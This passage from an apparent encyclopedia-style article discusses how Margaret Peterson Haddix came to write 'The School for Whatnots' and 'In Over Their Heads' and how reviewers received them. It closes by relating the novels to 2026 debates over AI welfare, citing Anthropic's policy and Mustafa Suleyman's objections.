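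Perhaps for that reason, robots matter less in the later book. The Horn Book Magazine (2022) called it "less a story about androids" than one about children, friendship and economic inequality. Haddix got the idea when she saw that M.M. Vaughan had a novel called *Friendroid* coming out and tried to guess its plot. Her guess was wrong, and she realised that she could use the plot she had imagined. In a letter to readers, she adds that she had been visiting schools around the country and was troubled by how differently rich and poor areas treated their children. As she worked, she also became more interested in how children cope with the lives their parents arrange for them, as Nick, Eryn, Ava and Jackson have to do.

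The reviews of *The School for Whatnots* were rather better than those of *In Over Their Heads*. Kirkus Reviews gave the novel a star, and Bear Pond Books' page for it quotes Kirkus's praise for its strong pacing and well-rounded characters. Publishers Weekly liked the friendships and twists but thought the narrator's frequent asides interrupted the action. It also noted that Haddix largely skips over how other kinds of prejudice combine with class.

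Some reviewers again found the ending too neat, this time in *The School for Whatnots*. School Library Journal recommends the book but complains that the conclusion offers no true solutions, because poverty persists alongside families rich enough to do something about it. The Horn Book Magazine also found the ending a bit unrealistic, but forgave it as part of a "feel-good wish-fulfillment fantasy." An unrealistic ending is harder to excuse on those grounds in *In Over Their Heads*, where the wish is for peace after two attempts at extermination.

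### Robot rights in 2026

Haddix said that people who were children when she wrote the novels "may well be the ones making decisions" about robot rights. Readers who were 8 to 12 when the sequel appeared are now about 17 to 22, but so far older people at technology companies are making most of those decisions. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous," according to TechSpot's December 2026 article *Anthropic wants to protect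 its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, because he thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Nothing suggests that Haddix's novels influenced either side, and today's chatbots are very different from Ava. But Suleyman is making two separate arguments, and both appear in *In Over Their Heads*. Nobody can be cruel to Ava if she feels nothing, but if she is merely dangerous, it may still be possible to wrong her.
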